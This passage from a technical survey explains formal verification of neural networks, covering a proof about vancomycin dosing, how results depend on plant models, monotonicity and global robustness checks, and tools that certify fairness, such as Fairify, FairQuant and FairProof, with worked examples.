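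The way a controller was trained also affects how long it takes to verify. For a robot that must drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with ordinary training and about two seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points. All the controllers in the comparison are small, with at most about a thousand units.

### A proof about drug dosing

Following a system step by step can only cover a limited time. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by dividing the work between a network verifier and a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written by people. Its network chooses a dose of the antibiotic vancomycin every 12 hours, based on the patient's age, weight, temperature, white blood cell count and current drug level. Too much vancomycin can damage the kidneys, so the goal is to prove that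 the drug level never exceeds a limit, C_safe, however many doses the patient receives.

In their model, the drug level from a single dose D rises and then falls:

$$C(D,t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

The constants describe how fast the patient absorbs the drug (kₐ), how fast they eliminate it (kₑ) and the volume it spreads through (V_d). The curve peaks at a time that does not depend on the dose, and the height of the peak is the dose multiplied by a number K, which is fixed for each patient. The network, f, therefore has to satisfy only

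$$0 \le c \le C_{safe} \;\Rightarrow\; c + K f(c) \le C_{safe}$$

where c is the level at the time of the decision. If the limit is 20 and the level is 15, for example, the new dose may add at most 5 at its peak. This condition is linear in the network's input and output, so Marabou can check it. It does so for all temperatures, blood counts, ages and weights within set ranges.

The proof assistant, Rocq, covers everything that happens over time. Doses are at least as far apart as a dose takes to peak, so when the patient receives a new dose, the earlier ones have all peaked and their combined level can only fall. The new dose adds at most K f(c), so the total stays below the limit until the next decision, when the same argument applies. Rocq's proof holds for any patient constants, but Marabou must recheck the network for each new set.

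Sirman and colleagues write the network's condition once, in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for both Marabou and Rocq. This prevents a mismatch between what Marabou checks and what the Rocq proof assumes. Rocq still accepts Marabou's answer without proof, so a bug in Marabou could invalidate the result. They name VerSAILLE as the closest earlier work. VerSAILLE derives the condition that a network must meet from a control rule already proved safe for all time.

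The guarantee covers only overdoses. A network that prescribed almost nothing would also pass, and the team did not evaluate how well their network treats infections.

### How much depends on the plant model

These proofs concern a few equations, while real aircraft and patients are far more complicated. Vancomycert treats the body as a single container, although more accurate models with several compartments exist. It also assumes that patients swallow vancomycin, but hospitals normally give it through a vein for severe infections. In the Lyapunov benchmark, the drone itself is a small neural network trained to imitate the equations of flight.

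A small change in how a system is modelled can reverse a verification result. One ARCH-COMP benchmark is a pendulum whose neural network controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools proved that the controller meets its specification. The fourth, immrax, modelled the controller as reacting continuously and found that the same network violates the specification.

The usual reply is to include the model's error in the specification. If the real next state always lies within δ of the predicted one, the designer can require

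$$h(s) \le 0,\; \|w\|_\infty \le \delta \;\Rightarrow\; h\big(p(s, k(s)) + w\big) \le 0$$

The error w becomes another input to the combined network. The proof then covers any real system that stays within δ of the model, however many variables the model leaves out, because w includes their whole effect on the next state. One ARCH-COMP benchmark, a simple model of a car, includes a small error of this kind in its acceleration.

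This answers the objection only if δ is correct, which a verifier cannot establish. Engineers have to measure δ, and their measurements apply to the conditions they tested. If a wet road reduces the car's braking from 8 to 6 metres per second squared, its stopping distance from 30 metres per second grows from 56 to 75 metres, and the original certificate no longer applies. A larger δ would cover the wet road, but it would also shrink the set of provably safe states, possibly to nothing.

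The reply therefore works best for machines such as cars and drones, because engineers know their physics well and can test it. It is weaker for patients, whose responses vary and are harder to measure. It is weaker still for controllers that steer by camera, because the model must also predict what the camera will see. Researchers have used image-generating networks to make this prediction.

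## Monotonicity and global robustness

One bad input is enough to show that a controller breaks a safety rule. A rule such as "a higher income never lowers the credit score" is a relational property, which means that a violation involves more than one input. Here it takes two applicants who differ only in income, where the one who earns more gets the lower score.

### Two copies of one network

Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, write such properties in the general form

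$$Q(x_1, \dots, x_k) \;\Rightarrow\; R(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_k)) \quad \text{for all } x_1, \dots, x_k$$

where Q compares the inputs with each other and R compares the outputs. With k = 1, this is an ordinary specification. With k = 2, joining two copies of the network, as described earlier, turns it into one. Q becomes a condition on the inputs of the combined network and R a condition on its outputs, so any complete verifier can search for a counterexample. The search is harder, though. Two copies of a collision-avoidance network have 600 units instead of 300, which squares the number of on-off combinations.

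### What monotonicity requires

A network f is monotonically increasing in input i if

$$x_i \le x'_i \;\text{ and }\; x_k = x'_k \text{ for every } k \ne i \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

When monotonicity covers several inputs, any of them may rise at once while the rest stay fixed. The property is global if it holds for every pair in the input range, and local if one member of the pair is a given case, such as a particular loan applicant. A local check needs only one copy of the network because the output for the given case is already known.

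Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) note in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* that a network is globally monotonic in several inputs if it is globally monotonic in each one separately. Any joint increase can be made one input at a time, and if the output never falls at any step, it can't fall overall. Checking each input separately is not enough when the check covers only changes from a single starting point. For example, an applicant who scores 2 might score 1 with either a lower income or a worse credit history, as monotonicity requires, but 3 with both. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) report such a case in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, in a network that predicts reoffending from criminal records. They found no violation when they varied each of its four monotone inputs alone, but found one when they varied inputs together.

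People who receive a score often expect it to be monotonic. In the loan data that Liu, Han and colleagues use, the predicted risk of default should not rise with income or length of employment, and should not fall with the number of bankruptcies. A driver should not get cheaper insurance by having another accident, and a patient's predicted risk of heart disease should not fall because their cholesterol went up. Violations are unfair and reward manipulation, such as an applicant understating their income.

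A monotonicity rule can be wrong. One rule that Sivaraman and colleagues test is that the predicted risk of heart disease never falls as resting blood pressure rises, but very low blood pressure can be a warning sign too. A certificate for this rule would prove that the network follows it everywhere, including at very low blood pressures, where it shouldn't. A network that gives every patient the same score would also satisfy the rule.

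### Bounding the copies separately or together

The network from the earlier examples, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), is monotone for x between −1 and 2. Proving this means showing that f(x′) − f(x) is never negative when x′ = x + d and d ≥ 0.

Bounding the two copies separately fails, even with perfect bounds. Each output lies between 0 and 1, so the bounds only show that the difference is between −1 and 1. Cutting the input range into short pieces doesn't solve the problem. If x and x′ both lie between 0.5 and 0.6, so do their outputs, and the bounds still allow a difference of −0.1.

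A better method tracks how much each unit changes from one copy to the other. When the input of a ReLU rises by d, its output rises by between 0 and d. Let Δh₁ and Δh₂ be the rises of the two units, so that f changes by Δh₁ − Δh₂. This is at least −d, which is not yet a proof, but one split on the first unit is enough to finish it:

- If x ≥ 0, the first unit is on in both copies, so Δh₁ is exactly d. Since Δh₂ is at most d, f does not fall.
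- If x ≤ 0, then f(x) = 0. All that remains is to show that f(x′) is not negative, which involves only one copy.

Now change one weight:

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$$

The outputs of g also range from 0 to 1, so separate bounds cannot distinguish g from f. But g is not monotone, and the pair (1, 2) is a counterexample because g(1) = 1 and g(2) = 0.

### Two methods from 2020

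Liu, Han and colleagues avoid the second copy by looking at slopes. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so it is monotone exactly when none of them slopes downwards. For a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \text{slope in input } \ell = \sum_i a_i w_{i\ell} z_i$$

where zᵢ is 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off. A mixed-integer solver finds the smallest slope over all inputs. For the two small networks, the slopes are z₁ − z₂ and z₁ − 2z₂. The second unit is never on without the first, so the smallest slopes are 0 for f, which proves it monotone, and −1 for g.

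They use this check as the last step of training. The training penalises downward slopes at 1,024 random points per step. If the solver still finds a downward slope afterwards, they make the penalty ten times larger and train again. The check took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine with 100 hidden units, but they consider exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 units.

For deeper networks, they check the layers in pairs. If every pair is monotone, so is the whole network, but a monotone network can contain pairs that are not, because two decreasing functions combine into an increasing one. The method is therefore incomplete for deep networks. To compensate, they train every pair to be monotone. Certification did not reduce accuracy. On the criminal records, their network was 68.8% accurate, compared with 67.9% for a deep lattice network, a design with built-in monotonicity. On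 the loan data, their network was 65.2% accurate, compared with 65.1% for the lattice network.

Sivaraman and colleagues built COMET to guarantee monotone predictions from networks that are not themselves monotone. Such networks are common. Ordinary training produced a network with counterexamples to monotonicity for up to half of the cars in a data set on fuel economy, and the share reached 98% across their four data sets. COMET corrects each prediction as the network makes it. A constraint solver searches the inputs that are lower in the monotone features and equal in the rest for the one with the highest output. If that output exceeds the network's prediction, COMET returns it instead. They call the corrected function the upper envelope and prove that it is monotone.

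The upper envelope of g is f, since it stays at 1 after g peaks. COMET can also use a lower envelope, which takes the lowest output over all inputs at or above the given one. For g this is 0 everywhere, because g(2) = 0. Both envelopes are monotone, but only the upper one is useful here. COMET picks the one that fits the training data better.

Correcting a prediction took a few seconds on the fuel data, while searching for the worst pair of inputs took 48 minutes for a single feature. Correction is much easier because one input in the pair is held constant. But the guarantee applies to the network and the solver together, so a company that deploys only the network loses it. Retraining on the counterexamples removed an average of 62% of the violations on test data, so it reduces the need for correction but doesn't replace it.

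### Database queries and aircraft parts

Two competition benchmarks include monotonicity. The first, NN4Sys, contains networks that replace parts of a computer system. Some predict where a database has stored a record. Others estimate how many records match a query, which helps the database plan its work. The monotonicity specifications compare these networks' estimates for two queries. NN4Sys had six networks in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) and has eleven in the 2026 edition that Ladner and colleagues describe.

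In *MonoM*, Yi, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe violations of such basic logic as a significant barrier to using these estimators in real databases. They add a training penalty that makes an estimator more monotone and more accurate. Their measure of monotonicity covers only the queries in a given workload, whereas a certificate covers every pair of queries in its specified range.

The second benchmark, from the aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace, has three convolutional networks that estimate how long a piece of equipment will keep working. Its monotonicity specifications are local. Each starts from a given set of readings, shifts some of them by 5% to 20%, and requires the estimate to move in the right direction. Local specifications are easier to verify, but a network could satisfy all of them and still predict a longer life for a more worn part elsewhere in its input range.

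### Monotone by construction

Designers can also build networks that cannot violate monotonicity. The simplest way is to allow only non-negative weights, so that no unit's output can fall when an input rises. But as Liu, Han and colleagues point out, a ReLU network of this kind is always convex, so its slope can never decrease. This rules out even f, which rises and then levels off. It would also rule out a credit score that rises quickly with an applicant's income at first and more slowly after that.

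Other designs are more flexible. Min-max networks, which combine linear functions by taking maxima and minima, can in theory approximate any monotone function, but both 2020 teams found them less accurate than their own methods. On the fuel data, with car weight as the monotone feature, the mean squared error was 9.91 for a min-max network, 16.77 for a deep lattice network and 8.92 for COMET. These comparisons are old and come from teams with a competing method. Francobaldi and colleagues list newer designs from 2023, which constrain the weights or the activation functions.

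Models other than neural networks can also be monotone by construction. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) predicts the remaining life of jet engines with 333 rules. The way the model adds up its outputs makes its estimates monotone, so no solver has to look for counterexamples. The guarantee applies to the damage the model estimates and does not help with a failure that its rules miss.

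In SMiLE, a large network computes hidden values, and two much smaller functions set a lower and an upper limit for each value. If a hidden value falls outside its limits, the model moves it to the nearest limit. A solver can therefore check the model without analysing the large network. It searches for a pair of inputs and any hidden values within the limits that would together violate the property, and training continues until it finds none. Francobaldi and colleagues achieved this for monotonicity on nine synthetic tasks with a single input.

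This method works poorly for monotonicity, however. The rule also covers pairs of identical inputs, and the solver still allows their hidden values to differ. The check can therefore succeed only if the upper and lower limits coincide wherever a hidden value affects the output. In that case the small functions alone determine the output. Properties with some tolerance leave a gap between the limits, so the large network can still affect the output.

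If a new model has to be monotone, it is usually better to build the property in than to check for it after training. The built-in guarantee holds for a network of any size and survives retraining, while checking whether a finished ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. Checking afterwards is still necessary for networks that someone else trained. It also covers relational rules that no standard architecture guarantees, including many fairness rules.

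### Global robustness and the decision boundary

Norm-ball robustness protects one image at a time. The obvious global version requires that any two similar inputs get the same label:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{class}(f(x)) = \mathrm{class}(f(x')) \quad \text{for all } x, x'$$

If a classifier's inputs fill a continuous range and it uses more than one label, it cannot give the same label to every pair of inputs within ε of each other. If we blend a picture that the network labels "cat" into one that it labels "dog", in steps no larger than ε, the label has to change at some step. The pictures just before and after that step are within ε of each other but have different labels. This is true for any positive ε, because a smaller ε only means more steps.

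One way to repair the definition is to compare scores instead of labels and allow a tolerance δ. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, use the condition

$$\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f_j(x) - f_j(x')| \le \delta$$

for one chosen output j. This suits controllers such as a cruise control, whose commands shouldn't jump when its readings barely change. The network f satisfies it with δ = ε, and joint tracking proves this without any splitting, because f changes by at most d in either direction. So does g, although it is not monotone.

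For classifiers, a bound on the score also gives a quick test of each prediction. Francobaldi and colleagues trained SMiLE models to recognise the digit zero, with a score that is positive for "zero" and negative otherwise. If no allowed change moves the score by more than δ, any prediction with a score beyond ±δ is safe. Checking 1,000 images this way took 0.03 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds for CROWN-IBP, a training method whose guarantees must be computed separately for each image. The global guarantee reduced accuracy somewhat. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, SMiLE's predictions were correct and provably safe on 90.6% of the images, compared with 99.0% for CROWN-IBP.

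The other repair uses the network's confidence, the probability that it assigns to its chosen label. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions. The asymmetric version requires x and x′ to have the same label whenever confidence at x is above a threshold τ. The symmetric version requires this only when confidence is above τ at both x and x′.

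One of their examples is a single-input classifier that assigns label A to positive inputs and label B to negative ones. Its confidence reaches 75% at about 1.1 and −1.1. Suppose τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5. The symmetric property holds because confident inputs with different labels are at least 2.2 apart, but the asymmetric property fails because a change of 1.5 can turn a confident A at 1.2 into an unconfident B at −0.3.

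The symmetric version makes sense if a person reviews every low-confidence prediction. An attacker then can't turn one confident answer into another, but can still overwhelm the reviewers with low-confidence cases. Neither version requires the labels to be correct, and a network that is never confident satisfies both.

### Verifying pairs of inputs in 2026

Athavale and colleagues' tool, TwoSafe, builds the closeness of the two inputs into the way it describes them. For a single input between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, it writes

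$$x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, \qquad x' = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c$$

where a, b and c vary freely between −1 and 1. This covers exactly the pairs that are at most 0.1 apart. Because both inputs share a, their difference is just 0.05(b − c), and TwoSafe tracks this difference through every layer along with the two copies. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the range of a, b or c. Cutting the input range itself at 0.5 would miss pairs on opposite sides of the cut, such as 0.48 and 0.52.

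The earlier tool for this property had handled at most 15 ReLU units. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold, among those the team tested, for which TwoSafe proved each version within two hours. Lower thresholds are stronger results because they cover more inputs.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | Asymmetric τ | Symmetric τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
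| Particle types at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Human activity from sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

These are large steps forward, but most of the permitted changes are tiny. The activity network's inputs range from −1 to 1, so ε = 0.001 is 0.05% of the range. Training also pushed many of that network's weights towards zero, which makes verification easier. The ACAS Xu result covers only the region of property 1, where the intruder is far away and much slower.

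Fukuda and colleagues' tool, SABRE, applies branch and bound to differences between the copies. It splits on which copy has the larger input at a given unit, instead of on whether the unit is on or off. In their small example, an ordinary split narrowed the bounds on the output difference to −0.15 and 0.15, while a split on the difference narrowed them to −0.067 and 0.15.

In tests of SABRE on 817 problems, bound propagation alone settled 115, and SABRE's splits settled another 204. Two versions that split individual units instead settled 93 and 98 beyond the 115. But on CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, splitting individual units did better, especially when the two inputs had to be very close together.

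SABRE is incomplete. For example, it cannot prove that f is monotone. When x′ ≥ x, the second copy has the larger input at both units, so SABRE has nothing left to split, but its bounds on the differences still allow f to fall by d. The proof of monotonicity needed a split on whether the first unit was on, which SABRE never makes.

In these results, "global" can also refer to only a small part of the input space. SABRE's image problems cover only pairs of images inside a small box around one starting picture, with a radius of 2 to 12 brightness levels out of 256. Such a certificate covers more than norm-ball robustness at the same picture, because both images can vary, but it does not extend to images outside the box.

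## Fairness constraints

Fairness usually requires a prediction to stay the same when a protected attribute changes, such as an applicant's gender, race or age. Like monotonicity, most fairness rules are therefore relational. They compare the network's outputs on two inputs, so a verifier can check them on two copies of the network. But some definitions of fairness depend on information that the network doesn't contain, such as how a person's attributes influence each other or how common each kind of applicant is.

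### Four definitions

Take a lender that approves an application if

$$\text{income} - 0.5 + 0.1a \ge 0$$

Incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the protected attribute a is either 0 or 1. Applicants with a = 1 need an income of 0.4, while those with a = 0 need 0.5.

Exact individual fairness means that two people who differ only in the protected attribute get the same decision:

$$f(x, a) = f(x, a') \quad \text{for all } x, a, a'$$

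where x stands for all the other attributes. To check this, a verifier needs only the network and a range for each input. The lender fails, because an income of 0.45 is enough with a = 1 but not with a = 0.

A broader definition covers people who are merely similar. Someone chooses a tolerance δᵢ for each attribute and requires

$$|x_i - x'_i| \le \delta_i \;\text{ for every } i \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x')$$

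Here x includes the protected attribute, whose tolerance is wide enough to cover all its values. With a tolerance of five years on age, for example, a woman of 40 and a man of 44 with the same job and income must get the same decision. If every unprotected attribute has a tolerance of zero, the constraint is the same as exact fairness.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, asks what would have happened if the same person had belonged to the other group. Belonging to that group might also have changed their schooling, job and income, so the definition needs a causal model. Let u be the characteristics that group membership does not influence, and let g be the model that turns u and a into a person's other attributes. In its simplest form, the condition is

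$$f(g(u, a), a) = f(g(u, a'), a') \quad \text{for all } u, a, a'$$

The full definition uses probabilities, because nobody can observe u directly. Suppose income is u + 0.2a, and a second lender ignores a and approves every income of at least 0.5. This lender satisfies exact fairness, but it rejects a person with u = 0.4 and a = 0, whose income is 0.4. It would have approved the same person with a = 1, because their income would have been 0.6.

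Group fairness compares approval rates instead of individuals. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, use a common version called demographic parity:

$$\frac{P(f = \text{yes} \mid \text{disadvantaged})}{P(f = \text{yes} \mid \text{advantaged})} \ge \gamma$$

with γ often set to 0.8. This requires a probability distribution over people. The first lender approves 50% of applicants with a = 0 and 60% of those with a = 1, a ratio of 0.83, so it passes this test although it fails exact fairness.

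Group fairness can miss much worse cases. A lender that approved applicants with incomes of at least 0.5 when a = 0 and incomes below 0.5 when a = 1 would have a perfect ratio of 1, yet changing a would reverse every decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) points out that some definitions of fairness are incompatible, so somebody has to choose between them before verification starts.

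### A counterexample or a percentage

A complete verifier checking the first lender for exact fairness would return a counterexample, such as an income of 0.45, and stop. It would give the same kind of answer for a lender that treated everyone unfairly. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) criticises Fairify, an early fairness verifier, and similar tools for this. Their counterexamples don't show which violations are serious, so developers can't tell what to fix first.

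This kind of yes-or-no answer is called qualitative certification. Quantitative certification measures how much of the input range is fair. One way is to keep halving the range and to set aside each piece that gives a clear answer. For the lender, four cuts give these pieces:

| Income | Decision if a = 0 | Decision if a = 1 | Result | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | reject | reject | fair | 25% |
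| 0.25 to 0.375 | reject | reject | fair | 12.5% |
| 0.375 to 0.4375 | reject | depends on income | undecided | 6.25% |
| 0.4375 to 0.5 | reject | approve | unfair | 6.25% |
| 0.5 to 1 | approve | approve | fair | 50% |

This proves that the lender treats at least 87.5% of incomes fairly and at least 6.25% unfairly. The true figures are 90% and 10%, since the value of a matters only for incomes from 0.4 up to 0.5. Each further cut halves the undecided part, but some of it always remains because repeated halving never produces a cut at exactly 0.4.

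### Verifying individual fairness

Biswas and Rajan (2022), in *Fairify*, tested 25 networks for exact fairness, most of them from Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models. The networks predict whether a bank's clients will open a term deposit, whether loan applicants in Germany are good credit risks, and whether people in the US census earn more than $50,000. When they gave each whole network to Z3, a general SMT solver, it reached an answer for only one within 30 hours.

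Fairify cuts the input range into boxes, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Many units are always off within a box, so Fairify can delete them before it calls the Z3 solver without changing the network's output there. This settled 19 networks within 30 minutes each, and smaller boxes and a one-hour limit settled three more. All 22 answers were counterexamples. Fairify did not certify any network over its whole input range, although it often certified individual boxes. For one small credit network, it certified 199 of 201 boxes and found counterexamples in the other two.

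Z3 could settle every box given unlimited time, so this part of Fairify is complete. But when Z3 times out, Fairify also deletes units that stayed off in 1,000 simulated runs, even though other inputs might turn them on. A certificate then covers only the reduced network, which Biswas and Rajan suggest using instead of the original.

In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry (2022) join two copies of a network and pass them to a complete verifier, so their tool is also complete. It handles both exact fairness and similarity measures. Their networks are small, with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units. They divided the inputs by categorical attributes, such as occupation and marital status, and counted the combinations for which the verifier found no counterexample. They also trained networks with a penalty for giving similar people different outputs. The table shows their results for exact fairness.

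| Data set | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty | Certified combinations, ordinary training | Certified combinations, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census incomes | 84.6% | 82.3% | 1.8% | 97.9% |
| German credit | 75.3% | 72.7% | 14.8% | 92.6% |
| Reoffending (Compas) | 68.3% | 65.1% | 47.2% | 100% |
| Law school | 87.6% | 84.9% | 34.2% | 70.1% |

A network that gives everyone the same answer is perfectly fair by this measure, so Khedr and Shoukry also report how often each network's output is yes. They compared global checks with local checks, which cover only people similar to someone in the data. With a tolerance of 0.07 on numerical attributes scaled from 0 to 1, the local check certified 100% of a census network and the global check 57%. With a tolerance of 0.05, the figures were 81% and 6%.

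The census network trained with the penalty also reached 100% under a similarity measure with a tolerance on numerical attributes. If age and working hours vary continuously, the network can reach 100% only by ignoring them and deciding by categorical attributes alone, for the same reason that no classifier can give every pair of similar pictures the same label. It still classified 82% of people correctly, so the categorical attributes apparently contained most of the useful information.

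*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) repeatedly halves the input range to measure how much of it is fair, as in the lender example. For each box, it computes bounds on the output for both groups. The whole box is fair if both outputs are certain to fall on the same side of the decision threshold, and unfair if they are certain to fall on opposite sides. Otherwise, FairQuant halves the box along the attribute with the largest estimated effect on the output. It stops after 20 cuts, or after 15 if random sampling finds a counterexample in the box, so it is sound but not complete.

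Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with Fairify on Fairify's 25 networks and seven others trained on Compas, a data set about criminal defendants. Four of the seven were larger than any of the 25. They found that Fairify could certify only networks of up to about 100 neurons, and only for parts of the input range. FairQuant found counterexamples for all 32 networks, while Fairify found them for 20. For the largest network, with 10,000 hidden units, FairQuant took 101 seconds to prove that 97.6% of the input range is fair and the remaining 2.4% unfair.

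That network has only six inputs, which suits a method that splits inputs. The census networks have 13 inputs, and for one with just 128 hidden units, FairQuant left 81% of the range undecided. Kim and colleagues also ran α,β-CROWN on two joined copies of a network. It found counterexamples within seconds but could not measure how much of the range was unfair.

### Bounding approval rates

Boetius and colleagues verify group fairness by repeatedly splitting the input space into boxes. Their algorithm, PV, adds up the probability of all boxes in which every input is certain to be approved, which gives a lower bound on the approval rate. Adding the undecided boxes gives an upper bound. PV keeps splitting until the bounds are tight enough to show whether the fairness constraint holds.

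In the lender example, the first three cuts, at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, are enough to prove demographic parity for γ = 0.8. They show that the approval rate is exactly 50% for a = 0 and between 50% and 62.5% for a = 1, so the ratio of the first rate to the second is at least 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. PV does not sample applicants, so an unlucky sample cannot make the result wrong.

PV took less than a minute on problems that FairSquare, an earlier tool for group fairness, could not solve in 15 minutes. Boetius and colleagues prove that PV is sound and, under mild conditions, complete. Completeness needs some such condition because, if the true ratio were exactly 0.8, the bounds could keep approaching it without PV ever reaching an answer.

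The proof holds only for the assumed distribution. Suppose that incomes in the group with a = 0 actually range from 0 to 0.8. The lender then approves 37.5% of that group, and the ratio falls to 0.63, so the same rule now fails the fairness constraint.

### Training and repair

Ordinary networks usually fail exact fairness, so Zhang and Sun (2025) build fairness into training in *Correct-By-Construction*. They start from a network with weights close to zero, which predicts almost nothing but is easy for a verifier such as Fairify to certify. They then update the weights in a way that they prove preserves fairness, so the trained network needs no further verification. The updates mask the protected attribute using randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes answer a sensitive question at random.

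*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a tool that changes a network after it has been trained. ProF takes 100 people from the training data and, for each person, computes bounds on the values that reach the network's last layer for everyone similar to them. It then adjusts the earlier layers to tighten these bounds. Finally, a mixed-integer solver searches for the smallest change to the last layer that provably gives each of the 100 people the same decision as everyone similar to them.

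In nine tests on four data sets, ProF removed every violation among the 100 people and those similar to them. The guarantee does not extend to anyone else, but other people benefited too. Across the full data sets, the share of people whose decision could be altered by changing a protected attribute fell from an average of 10.6% to 0.4%. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and each repair took about 18 seconds. ProF is not a complete verifier, because it relies on bounds that may be too loose to find the smallest possible repair.

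### Proxies for the protected attribute

A lender can satisfy exact fairness without any of these tools by removing the protected attribute from the network's inputs. If the network has an input for it, the lender can enter the same value for every applicant. Either way, the guarantee holds trivially for a network of any size, but other inputs can still reveal which group a person belongs to.

Suppose that the first lender replaces a with p, which is 1 for some postcodes and 0 for others, and that p equals a for 90% of people in each group at every income. It now approves an application if

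$$\text{income} - 0.5 + 0.1p \ge 0$$

This rule satisfies exact fairness because it never uses a. But it approves 59% of applicants with a = 1 and 51% of those with a = 0, a gap of 8 percentage points, down from the original 10. Khedr and Shoukry cite evidence of such discrimination in housing, criminal justice and education. Boetius and colleagues conclude that exact fairness is not enough, and note that withholding the attribute can make a system less fair.

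Exact verification is useful for diagnosing a network that already uses the protected attribute, because it shows where the attribute changes decisions. But as a certificate of fairness, it adds little beyond what removing the attribute would guarantee.

A similarity measure can deal with known proxies. If the tolerance for postcode covers every postcode, the network has to give the same decision wherever the applicant lives. Biswas and Rajan ran queries of this kind, for instance checking whether a census network could ever treat two people differently when they differed in race and possibly in marital status. Fairify found counterexamples for 21 of the 25 networks in one round of such queries and for 22 in the other.

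This approach requires someone to decide which attributes are proxies, and the network loses any legitimate information in those attributes. Income may also be a proxy, but a lender that had to ignore it would have little left to base its decisions on. A small tolerance on income does not solve this, because even a lender that ignores a and approves every income of at least 0.5 would fail for treating incomes of 0.49 and 0.51 differently.

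A causal model is more selective because it can separate the part of a person's income that comes from group membership from the rest. If the model consists of linear formulas or is itself a ReLU network, a designer could place it in front of the two copies and use an ordinary verifier. The verifier would not check the causal model itself, just as it does not check a model of a car's physics, and causal models of society are much harder to test. Kim and colleagues describe exact fairness as a form of counterfactual fairness without probabilities. The two coincide if the protected attribute has no influence on any other attribute, but critics who raise the proxy problem dispute that assumption.

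A group fairness check can detect proxies that nobody has named, because it compares only outcomes. Suppose again that incomes in the group with a = 0 range from 0 to 0.8, and that a lender approves every income of at least 0.5 regardless of a. The lender approves 37.5% of this group and 50% of the other, so it fails demographic parity with a ratio of 0.75. Verification can't settle whether this is discrimination or a fair response to a difference in income.

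### Applicants who do not exist

Individual fairness is usually a claim about every combination of attributes within the permitted ranges. For example, one of Fairify's counterexamples is a pair of 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week. Kim and colleagues count more than 435 trillion possible applicants for a German credit network with nine hidden units, while the data set describes only 1,000.

If a verifier proves fairness for the whole range, including these imaginary people is harmless, because the proof covers the real ones too. They become a problem when the network fails verification or when the result is a percentage. Tests by Ma and colleagues show that the share of unfair inputs can be much higher or lower than the share of real people who might be treated unfairly. For a census network, a change in age could alter the decision for 3.7% of randomly generated people but for 21.6%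 of the people in the data. For a bank network, the figures were 6.7% and 1.1%.

Restricting the input range makes the results more realistic. Fairify accepts queries about a chosen group, such as salespeople with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week. But simple limits exclude real people as well as unrealistic inputs. A certificate for applicants under 80 does not cover an 82-year-old, and a company could choose limits that leave out the cases where its network is unfair. Kim and colleagues note that their method could weight each box by how many people it contains, but this requires the same kind of distribution that group fairness does.

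### A certificate for each applicant

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, certify one decision at a time, so every certificate concerns a real applicant. For an applicant x*, their system reports a radius ε such that

$$\|x_u - x^*_u\|_2 \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(x^*)$$

where the subscript u means that the distance counts only unprotected attributes. The protected ones can take any value. To find ε, the system fixes the protected attributes at each possible combination of values, measures how far the applicant is from a different decision, and takes the smallest distance.

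With the first lender, an applicant with an income of 0.7 has a radius of 0.2, because someone with a = 0 would need to lose that much income to be rejected. An applicant with an income of 0.45 has no valid radius, since changing a alone reverses the decision. The radius can also shrink for reasons unrelated to discrimination. At an income of 0.51 it is 0.01, and it would be just as small if the lender ignored a.

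FairProof also lets a bank keep its network secret. Before using the network, the bank publishes a commitment, a code that ties the bank to particular weights without revealing them. The bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each decision, which lets the customer check that the bank calculated the certificate correctly from those weights. The bank therefore can't use a different network for some customers. To keep the proof manageable, FairProof reports a lower bound on the radius instead of the exact value.

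The tested networks had two hidden layers of two to eight units. On the German credit data, creating a certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes, and the proof was 43.5 kilobytes. Yadav and colleagues warn that the method may not be practical for very large networks. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that FairProof does not need a reference data set, which a dishonest company could forge to make its network look fair. But because FairProof issues each certificate along with a decision, a regulator gets no guarantee about the network before the bank starts using it.

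## Semantic input sets

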